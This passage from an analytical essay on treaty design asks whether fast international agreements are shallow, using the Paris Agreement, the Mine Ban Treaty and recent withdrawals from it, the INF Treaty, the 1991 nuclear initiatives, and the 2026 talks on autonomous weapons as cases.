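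The legal form of the Paris Agreement helps to explain its fast ratification. Its emissions targets were not legally binding, so President Obama could join without a vote in the Senate, where a treaty with binding targets had no prospect of approval. The United States and China joined together in September 2016. To enter into force, Paris needed 55 parties with 55% of world emissions. Kyoto needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%, so after President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, Kyoto could not enter into force without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004.

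On the last day in Paris, the Americans noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They objected because, with that word, the administration might have needed the Senate's consent. The organisers changed it to "should", treating the change as a technical correction. Other governments also had a reason to hurry in 2016, since they wanted the agreement in force before the American presidential election that November.

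Kyoto's history gives little support to the idea that more time makes an agreement stronger, because the years between its adoption and its entry into force gave some governments time to weaken it. In *Rational design in motion*, Thompson (2010) finds that up to 1997 governments mostly wanted flexible rules because they were uncertain about the future. The flexibility they added afterwards had more to do with self-interest and bargaining power. In 2001, for example, Russia obtained nearly double its original allowance of credits for managing its forests. Thompson notes that flexibility can partly substitute for shallow commitments, because both lower the cost of complying.

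The national targets under Paris are too weak to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing a limit of 1.5°C. If governments carried out all their pledges, global emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest assessment, published in October 2026 and covered in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after a temporary overshoot, would take a 45% cut. A good chance of staying below 2°C would take a 24% cut, according to UNEP's summary, which a climate blog reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

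ABC News reports in *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if every country kept its promises and by 2.8°C if current policies continued. The pledges would therefore reduce warming by only 0.2°C beyond what governments are already doing. Measured against current policies, the Paris Agreement is shallow. But some of those policies may exist because of the agreement, in which case this comparison understates its effect.

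The outlook has improved since 2015. When governments adopted the agreement, projected warming was 3–3.5°C, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an account of UNEP's 2025 report in the Vietnamese journal Tạp chí Môi trường. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also notes that solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Nobody has fully separated the agreement's effect from that of cheap solar panels.

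Governments have not reliably met even the binding part of the agreement, the duty to submit targets. Only about a third of countries had announced their 2035 targets by 30 September 2025 (Dawn, 2025), and about two thirds had submitted new pledges by the time of the 2026 assessment.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. The second took effect in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that this withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the projected improvement. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country.

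The Paris Agreement's soft terms may not be to blame for the US withdrawals. Binding targets did not keep Canada in Kyoto, which it decided to leave in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. A binding Paris Agreement would probably have lacked the United States from the beginning, as Kyoto did, instead of losing it twice.

### When a narrow agreement removes a real harm

A parent worried about radioactive milk in 1962 would have judged the 1963 treaty by its effect on fallout, whereas people who call it a failure usually judge it by the arms race. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The United Nations committee that studies radiation estimates that the world's average yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963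 and had dropped by more than 90% by 2000.

The treaty accounts for only part of that fall. Testing had reached a record in 1962, so fallout would probably have declined somewhat anyway. The three powers had also stopped testing without a treaty for nearly three years from late 1958. But that pause ended in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and both superpowers were soon testing in the atmosphere again. The treaty's ban has held for more than sixty years, through later crises. The treaty was narrow in scope but deep on atmospheric testing, which its parties had been doing on a large scale and stopped completely.

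The ban worked partly because testing moved underground, and a bomb exploded deep underground usually releases very little into the air. The three signatories continued their weapons programmes but stopped poisoning people thousands of kilometres away. In the earlier fishing example, by contrast, fleets that cannot catch cod turn to haddock, and the damage moves from one stock to another. France and China kept adding fallout, though much less than the signatories had produced. The narrow ban would have achieved little if underground tests had been as dirty as atmospheric ones, or if the holdouts had tested on the same scale as the superpowers.

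The accident conventions offer a smaller benefit of the same kind. A warning gives neighbouring governments time to check food and keep people indoors, though it does not prevent the accident. The American expert argued in 1986 that reactors and fuel plants posed the greatest risk to the public. If that is right, the convention covers most of the problem despite its exemption for weapons. The Paris Agreement is harder to defend this way because it covers a very wide range of activities but its requirements are weak. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a weak agreement could not completely remove any separate part of the harm.

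The test ban had a modest effect on the arms race. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. Kimball and Boese add that once the most visible damage had stopped, the public put less pressure on governments to ban the remaining tests. This is a real drawback of solving only the visible part of a problem, and it would count heavily against the treaty if a full ban had been achievable in the 1960s. A full ban was probably out of reach, though, because Khrushchev refused inspections and the American military was opposed.

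## Which agreements came quickly because major powers were left out?

On 5 October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference on landmines in Ottawa by inviting the governments present to return by the end of 1997 and sign a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The proposal surprised most of the diplomats there. On 3 December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

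The signatories accepted a binding and almost complete ban, so weak terms do not explain how quickly they got their treaty. If they gave up anything for speed, it was the participation of several of the countries with the world's largest armies.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Until then, governments had dealt with mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In May 1996, after more than two years of work, they adopted a revised protocol on mines. It requires antipersonnel mines to be detectable and mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. But armies could keep using mines, and governments could put off some of the rules for nine years.

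Dozens of governments already wanted a complete ban on mines. The Clinton administration proposed negotiating one in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of about 60 states, mainly because Russia and China were members. But the Conference worked by consensus and never started negotiations on mines.

Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium, South Africa and others organised their own talks instead. Austria drafted a text, governments discussed it at meetings in the first half of 1997, and they negotiated the final version in Oslo that September. To take full part, a government had to endorse the aim of a total ban. If the conference could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. The least enthusiastic government therefore no longer had the veto on which Underdal's law depends.

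### The exemptions the United States wanted

The United States joined the talks only in August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened. Its negotiators wanted to keep using mines in South Korea to slow a North Korean invasion. They also wanted an exemption for the antipersonnel mines that American forces scatter among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. Their other requests included a right to withdraw in wartime and a delay of up to nine years before parts of the ban applied.

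The other governments refused. The Americans asked for an extra day to find support, did not find enough, and dropped their proposals on 17 September. President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the text the next day.

Gilligan argues that a treaty can admit a reluctant state on milder terms without relaxing anyone else's. By that reasoning, refusing to let the United States keep its mines in Korea was a mistake, since the other countries could have allowed it and still given up their own. But other countries with dangerous borders could then have asked for the same treatment, such as Finland along its border with Russia, and India and Pakistan along theirs. Campaigners also wanted to make mines shameful to use, as chemical weapons are, and an exception for the world's strongest army would have made that harder.

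Two more years of talks would probably not have brought the United States into a total ban. Clinton said in 1998 that the country would sign by 2006 if the military could find alternatives to mines, but President Bush dropped that goal in 2004. In 2022 President Biden again sought to make joining possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, but the United States still has not joined. More time might have produced a treaty with an exemption for Korea. The governments at Oslo were therefore choosing mainly between a strict ban and American participation, and they finished quickly because they had decided not to bargain much over how strict the ban would be.

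### What the members took on

The treaty prohibits using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and governments can't attach reservations. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their mined land. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation.

By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy, long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Clearing land has taken much longer than the negotiators planned. Of the 32 members that still have land to clear, 26 have been clearing it for 20 years or more, under repeatedly extended deadlines. In 2025 deminers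 cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

The total of 55 million mines destroyed under the Mine Ban Treaty overstates how much the treaty demanded of its members, because states that had little use for mines were the most likely to join, and some would have scrapped old stocks anyway. Finland is a better test of what the treaty demanded, because its army had planned to use mines against an invasion. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

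The treaty is weaker on verification. Members report on their own compliance every year and can send fact-finding missions to investigate a suspected breach, but it has no permanent inspectorate. More than 50 members have not passed the national laws they need to enforce the ban.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Governments used the same method twice more. In November 2006 the members of the conventional weapons convention failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo the following February, and they adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions 15 months later. In December 2016 the United Nations General Assembly voted to open talks on banning nuclear weapons, and governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons within seven months.

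| Treaty | Talks launched | Text adopted | Entry into force | Weapons its members destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | More than 55 million mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | Almost 1.5 million munitions |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 | None |

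The cluster munitions treaty lets its members fight alongside states that use cluster munitions, which was one large concession to allies of the United States. Britain and other NATO countries could therefore give up their own stocks and still join operations with the United States. The United States, Russia and Ukraine all stayed out. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023.

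On paper, the nuclear ban treaty is as strict as the Mine Ban Treaty, and 122 governments voted for its text. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The treaty's members had no nuclear weapons to give up, and nearly all of them had already promised never to acquire any under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty is therefore shallow. Its supporters hope it will influence the holdouts over time by making nuclear weapons less acceptable, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or disarmed because of it.

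The mine treaty could do more because many of its members owned the weapon they were banning, and several, including Italy, had been major exporters.

### How much the mine holdouts mattered

More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines, and 41 had stopped by about 2020, according to Amnesty International USA. In 2025, Landmine Monitor listed 12 countries that produce mines or reserve the right to, all outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing them.

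International trade in mines is also small, but the treaty is not the only reason. The United States stopped its exports in 1992, and open trade had largely ended before the Ottawa conference. Among non-members, Iran has recently advertised mines for sale, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in late 2024.

Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half of these casualties were in two countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines. In Syria, where the war has mostly ended, people are returning home to land that is still contaminated.

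These casualty totals are a poor measure of what the treaty has achieved. Nobody counted casualties systematically before 1999, and the 26,000 a year that campaigners often cited in the 1990s was a rough guess. Recorded casualties fell below 4,000 in 2013 and then rose again, but they depend on wars as well as on mine clearance. The totals also include victims of other explosives. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines 1,540. Armed groups make many of the improvised mines, and they would not have stopped if the United States or Russia had signed the treaty. Still, casualties from factory-made mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, a period that includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

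Among the holdouts, Russia, Myanmar and Syria did more harm than the United States, which had asked for exemptions at Oslo. American forces have not used antipersonnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002. An exemption for Korea might have persuaded the United States and perhaps South Korea to join, but there is little reason to think the other three would have followed. When a small group of countries cuts pollution, increases elsewhere can cancel the cuts. This kind of leakage was not a serious problem for the mine ban, because an army that stops laying mines doesn't give other armies a reason to lay more.

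### Whether the treaty changed American conduct

Supporters of the treaty argue that it influenced even the states that refused to join. Amnesty International USA points out that the United States had followed many of the treaty's rules without signing it, having exported no mines since 1992 and produced none since 1997.

The dates do not support this argument very well, because the United States stopped using and exporting mines before the treaty existed. There are other explanations too. The country already had millions of mines in stock, it fought few wars in which they would have been useful, and Congress had turned against exports on its own.

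American policy after 1997 is better evidence of the treaty's influence. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts that in 2014 President Obama ended production of antipersonnel mines and ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Biden restored similar limits in 2022. Outside Korea, his administration also promised not to help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. The United States probably would not have adopted a rule in those terms without the treaty.

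But these limits were easy to remove. President Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, with the White House saying the restrictions could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". In November 2024 the Biden administration broke its own policy by sending mines to Ukraine to stop Russian infantry attacks. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the remaining Biden rules with an interim policy that has no geographic limits and lets regional commanders approve the use of mines. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, was to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days.

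The interim policy keeps some restrictions. American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them, although the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits these mines too. Hegseth's memorandum also commits the department to the May 1996 protocol, whose weakness led Canada and others to look for a different forum. That protocol still sets some rules for the United States almost thirty years later. It has done less to restrain Russia, which is also a party and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

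The treaty probably had some influence on the United States, but much less than membership would have had. An American president can change landmine policy with a memorandum, while a treaty member has to give six months' notice to withdraw and can't leave during a war.

### The withdrawals along Russia's border

Five states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires six months' notice of withdrawal. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland announced two weeks later that it would also withdraw. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

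The treaty still has 162 members because Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined at about the same time. But it used to cover every NATO country except the United States, and it now covers 26 of 32. Finland plans to acquire one million mines (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*), roughly the number it destroyed after joining.

Military necessity doesn't fully explain these decisions. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal, and their commander argued that more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no current need to leave. Three months later the ministers recommended leaving anyway, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice".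 They may have wanted to send a signal to Moscow and their own voters, or judged that the danger had grown since those assessments.

Russia never joined the treaty, but the five countries joined anyway while war seemed unlikely, Finland and Poland as late as 2012. Once war seemed possible, they were no longer willing to give up a weapon that Russia was using. Only these five of the 166 members left, but they were members for whom the ban required a real sacrifice. A member with no hostile neighbour gives up very little by staying, so the treaty could keep most of its members and still lose much of its depth.

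Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty has no provision for this. Ukraine argues that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending some treaties under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Landmine Monitor responds that this rule does not apply during armed conflict, and that Ukraine knew it was accepting a ban that holds in wartime. It also reports growing signs that Ukraine has used mines, though it cannot determine how many.

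Two of the powers that refused to sign in 1997 have weakened the mine ban in the same war. Russia gave a member a reason to want mines, and the United States supplied them. Because Russia had never accepted the rule its neighbours kept, they could not accuse it of a breach. They could have done so if it had joined, though it might still have broken the treaty, as members sometimes do.

### The choice facing the autonomous weapons talks

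Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. Their review conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it should. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding treaty, counted 98 states in favour of one in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

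Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the week. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", and overnight this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

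Under the final text, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but the text does not settle whether that instrument will be binding. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports a softened agreement that extends the talks to 2028 without a commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty.

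This is an example of Underdal's law, and taking longer has not produced more depth. Years of consensus talks have led to a weaker mandate than most participants wanted. Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as Canada did in 1996, or ask the General Assembly for a mandate, as the sponsors of the nuclear treaty did. Either way, they could probably have a text within two years.

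It is less clear what such a treaty would change. Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of these weapons, and both want to remain free to develop them as they choose. If they and most other countries building autonomous weapons stayed out, the result could resemble the nuclear treaty, with strict rules for states that had little to give up. One difference is that armies have not yet deployed autonomous weapons widely. Many potential members could still forgo weapons they would otherwise buy in the next decade, so the treaty would change their behavior more than the nuclear treaty changes that of its members.

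The events on Russia's border suggest that countries such as Finland and Poland would refuse. They would not give up mines while Russia used them, and they would probably be even less willing to give up autonomous drones. A country can manage without mines even if its enemy has them, as the Latvian commander argued, but it might lose battles if its enemy has faster autonomous weapons. Compliance would also be harder to check, since a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

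Governments can use more than one forum. A strict treaty and the weaker 1996 protocol both cover mines, and the protocol binds some of the powers that stayed out of the treaty. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could draft their own treaty now and keep attending the consensus talks, in the hope of getting at least a few rules that bind Russia and the United States. If they wait until 2028 to start a separate treaty, armies that come to rely on these weapons in the meantime will be harder to persuade. Waiting makes sense only if the major powers are likely to accept a serious binding text by then, and in November Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

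## Have any quick agreements been demanding from the start?

A full counterexample to the sceptical reading would be an agreement that came quickly, required large changes and included the states that mattered most. The Mine Ban Treaty was quick and demanding, but several of the states with the largest armies stayed out of it. The Montreal Protocol included most of the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but its first cuts were modest compared with later ones.

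The two best candidates concern nuclear weapons. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required them to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the autumn of 1991 they announced, eight days apart and without signing anything, that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons.

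### From walkout to treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO responded in 1979 by offering talks and planning to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, a proposal that became known as the zero option. The Soviet Union refused and wanted British and French nuclear forces counted in the Western total. Its negotiators walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving. The two governments held no talks on these missiles in 1984, according to the history in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

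Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed that each side could keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe. But Gorbachev would accept this only if Reagan also agreed to limit his Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build missile defences, and the summit failed. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on the missiles. The Americans presented a draft on 4 March, and the two leaders signed the treaty on 8 December.

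The treaty was signed nine months after the draft and less than three years after talks resumed. But formal talks had started in 1981, so the treaty took six years in all, much longer than Guest's average for bilateral arms control treaties. It was quick only in its last stage and compared with what people expected after the walkout.

Some of those expectations are on record from before the treaty. According to Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Secretary of State Alexander Haig opposed the zero option in 1981 because he thought it could not be a basis for negotiations. Arms control experts in both American parties saw it as a delusion or a way to avoid negotiating. After Reykjavik, Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the Soviets had taken "a major step backward" by linking every nuclear issue. In February 1987, ten months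 before the signing, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told American visitors he doubted that the talks could make any progress in Reagan's last two years, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

Later recollections are weaker evidence, and they conflict. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) says the talks often seemed "on a slow road to nowhere" until the final stage. But an American diplomat quoted in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) remembers being confident that Moscow would eventually drop the linkage, because blocking a missile treaty would do it too much political damage.

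### What Moscow changed

In 1986 Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces, and in February 1987 he stopped linking a missile treaty to missile defence. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, give several reasons for the second concession. Soviet scientists doubted that the American defences would work, and Gorbachev had come to see the United States as less of a threat. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Moscow needed a missile treaty soon if it wanted a larger one on strategic weapons before Reagan left office.

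The Soviet government also accepted inspectors, whom Khrushchev had refused in 1963. In March 1987 it surprised the Americans by embracing inspections at "any time and place", and at that point it was willing to go further than the United States was.

The most disputed concession was the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet army had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to include it in April 1987 and kept Akhromeyev out of the discussion. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an opportunity to replace Sokolov. The concession was smaller than it looked, because the missile's real range was up to 600 kilometres, according to documents that Savranskaya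 and Blanton found.

Most of the late changes strengthened the agreement, contrary to what a sceptic would expect. The Reykjavik formula would have left each side with 100 warheads on these missiles, but by July 1987 both governments had agreed to keep none anywhere in the world and to include missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Inspections were a partial exception. The final text limited short-notice visits to sites that the parties had declared, which was less than Moscow had been prepared to accept.

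### How much the treaty demanded

The two countries finished destroying their missiles in May 1991, within the treaty's three-year limit.

| Missiles destroyed | Range 1,000–5,500 km | Range 500–1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

These totals somewhat overstate what the two sides gave up. The figures in Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* show that roughly half of the missiles were not deployed in 1987, including all of the shorter-range American ones. The Soviet total also includes 155 older missiles that the SS-20 was replacing. But the Soviet Union also destroyed 654 SS-20s and 239 SS-23s, and the United States gave up missiles that it was still installing in Europe. The treaty was deep whether the baseline is conditions at signature or the earlier trend.

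The INF Treaty's scope was narrow. Critics at the time pointed out that the missiles it covered made up only 3 to 4% of existing nuclear arsenals (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). It exempted missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and it let each side keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed. By 1990 the United States was reportedly preparing to put warheads from its Pershing II missiles into bombs.

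Like the 1963 test ban, the treaty was narrow and deep, but its verification was much stronger. Inspectors checked each side's initial declarations, watched the destruction of missiles and visited declared sites at short notice. The United States could also monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years. The two countries carried out more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to the reference article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

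### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles, about 2,150 weapons in total. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. His pledges also covered nuclear mines and some air-defence warheads. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, extended the pledges in January 1992.

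These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were parallel announcements, with no negotiated text, legal force or inspections. Moscow did not disclose how many tactical weapons it had. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov later put the number at about 21,700 in 1991 and estimated that the pledges would eliminate 13,700 of them. Other estimates are lower, but the initiatives probably covered several times as many weapons as the 1987 treaty. Unlike the treaty, they also required both countries to destroy warheads.

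So a nonbinding promise can still be demanding. Avoiding a treaty probably helped here, because to write one on tactical weapons, negotiators would have had to work out how to count and inspect warheads, a problem they had never solved. The treaty on strategic weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991 had taken nine years, even though it mainly limited missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count.

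Leaving out verification made it hard to tell whether Russia kept its promises. The United States dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. Russia said in 2000 that it had nearly finished its own reductions, but in 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a State Department official, expressed considerable concern that it had not fulfilled all its commitments. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the pledges were goodwill gestures, not obligations. More recent American estimates put the Russian stock at 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads. Washington believes some of these are for ground-launched missiles, which Russia had promised to stop arming with nuclear weapons. If the estimates are about right, Russia broke part of its promise but got rid of most of its tactical weapons.

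It is less clear how many of these weapons the two countries would have kept without the initiatives. A study by the American Joint Staff had already found that nuclear artillery shells were expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Moscow also had reasons to bring warheads home, since thousands were in republics about to become independent and many were nearing the end of their service lives.

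Both countries would probably have scrapped a large share of their tactical weapons within a decade or so anyway, but the initiatives seem to have made the withdrawals faster and more complete. The Pentagon's policy staff had strongly opposed eliminating the artillery shells, and only the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat.

### Two parties and one class of weapon

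Both cases may have been unusually easy, because each involved two parties and one class of weapon. The small number of parties must have helped, but it can't explain the timing, because the same two governments had made no progress on the same missiles between 1981 and 1983. They also needed some help from others in 1987. West Germany promised to scrap 72 missiles of its own, and the five European countries that hosted American missiles had to let Soviet inspectors in.

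Narrow scope explains more of the speed. Gorbachev wanted to halve strategic arsenals and restrain missile defence, and he got the missile treaty quickly by setting those aims aside. He hoped to sign the strategic treaty in 1988, but it wasn't signed until 1991. The sceptic is therefore right that Moscow gave up scope for speed. But there is little sign that holding out would have produced the larger package sooner, because the Reagan administration had refused to link the issues and was divided over strategic cuts.

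Leaving out other countries did little harm at first. When the INF Treaty was signed in 1987, China had few missiles of the banned ranges, while the Soviet Union had 162 SS-20s threatening China. Some Soviet officers already disliked a treaty that ignored East Asia. Thirty years later, China had one of the world's largest arsenals of such missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. China built the missiles for its own purposes, such as threatening Taiwan and American bases, and probably would have done so without the treaty, so this was not leakage in the usual sense.

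The United States gave a Russian violation as its official reason for leaving the INF Treaty. It first alleged in July 2014 that Russia had broken the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied this and accused the United States of breaches. The treaty's inspections had ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), so neither side could use them to settle the dispute. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, complaining about both Russia's conduct and China's freedom to build the missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

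Both reasons probably mattered. NATO's members backed the charge against Russia, and few governments will stay in an arms treaty that they think the other side is breaking. But the United States could have answered the Russian missile with weapons launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. And the US Army first sent its new medium-range missile launchers abroad in 2024, to the Philippines, where their missiles could reach China.

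China's absence therefore weakened the treaty in the long run, but it was a poor reason to have waited in 1987. China had little to give up and little reason to admit inspectors, so a three-way negotiation might well have failed. Even if the American charge is correct, the treaty without China kept two arsenals free of these missiles for more than two decades.

### When one side has already decided to retreat

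A harder objection is that the treaty was both quick and deep because the Soviet Union had changed its mind about what it wanted. On this view, the treaty merely recorded a retreat that Gorbachev had already chosen. Downs and colleagues raise a similar doubt about all the arms treaties of the period, and the objection also fits Fearon's account of quick deals.

Much of the evidence fits. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and he made most of the major concessions in the 1987 INF Treaty talks. The American Pershing II missile could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes, and he later compared it to "a pistol held to our head". He could give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and still believe his country was safer.

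But a change of mind alone did not remove any missiles. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet war planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would wipe out their advantage in conventional forces, yet the Soviet Union then deployed hundreds of SS-20s. Gorbachev later offered to trade the missiles, not to scrap them unilaterally. His military supported the treaty because it would remove the American missiles, but the generals would have kept the SS-23 if the decision had been theirs.

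The Americans were not about to withdraw their missiles either. As late as September 1987, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued for keeping some of the missiles with conventional warheads, and Reagan overruled him. Without a treaty, both countries would probably have kept most of their modern missiles for at least a few more years.

The objection is stronger for 1991, when the Soviet state was breaking up and the American military no longer wanted many of the weapons it gave up. Those pledges were demanding as written, but they probably changed less than the number of weapons suggests.

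The 1987 treaty was binding and deep, it included both countries whose missiles had caused the crisis, and its terms grew stronger as the signing approached, so speed should not be treated as a sign of weak terms. A sceptic can still argue that such agreements depend on something negotiators rarely control. Two years of talks produced nothing while Soviet policy stayed the same, and nine months were enough once it had changed. Observers who expected deadlock in 1984 were judging the governments they knew, and few foresaw how far the next Soviet leader would go.

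If an agreement has to wait until governments' interests change, they have a reason to act quickly once that happens, because the chance may not last. Gorbachev's opponents in the army were already attacking the INF Treaty in 1987, and four years later the defence minister who had replaced Sokolov joined the coup against him. If the two sides had insisted on settling strategic weapons and missile defence at the same time, they might still have been negotiating over the SS-20s when the coup began.

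## When do shallow agreements deepen, and when do they stay shallow?

On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework convention that did not require them to cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Less than eight years later, the countries that had built on it agreed that industrialised countries would stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important of these chemicals, by 1996. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also started out weak, because it did not provide for verification, and its members are still discussing whether to add any.

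The European air pollution convention of 1979 is harder to classify. Its parties tightened the rules repeatedly, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall in pollution would have happened anyway.

### From no controls to a phase-out

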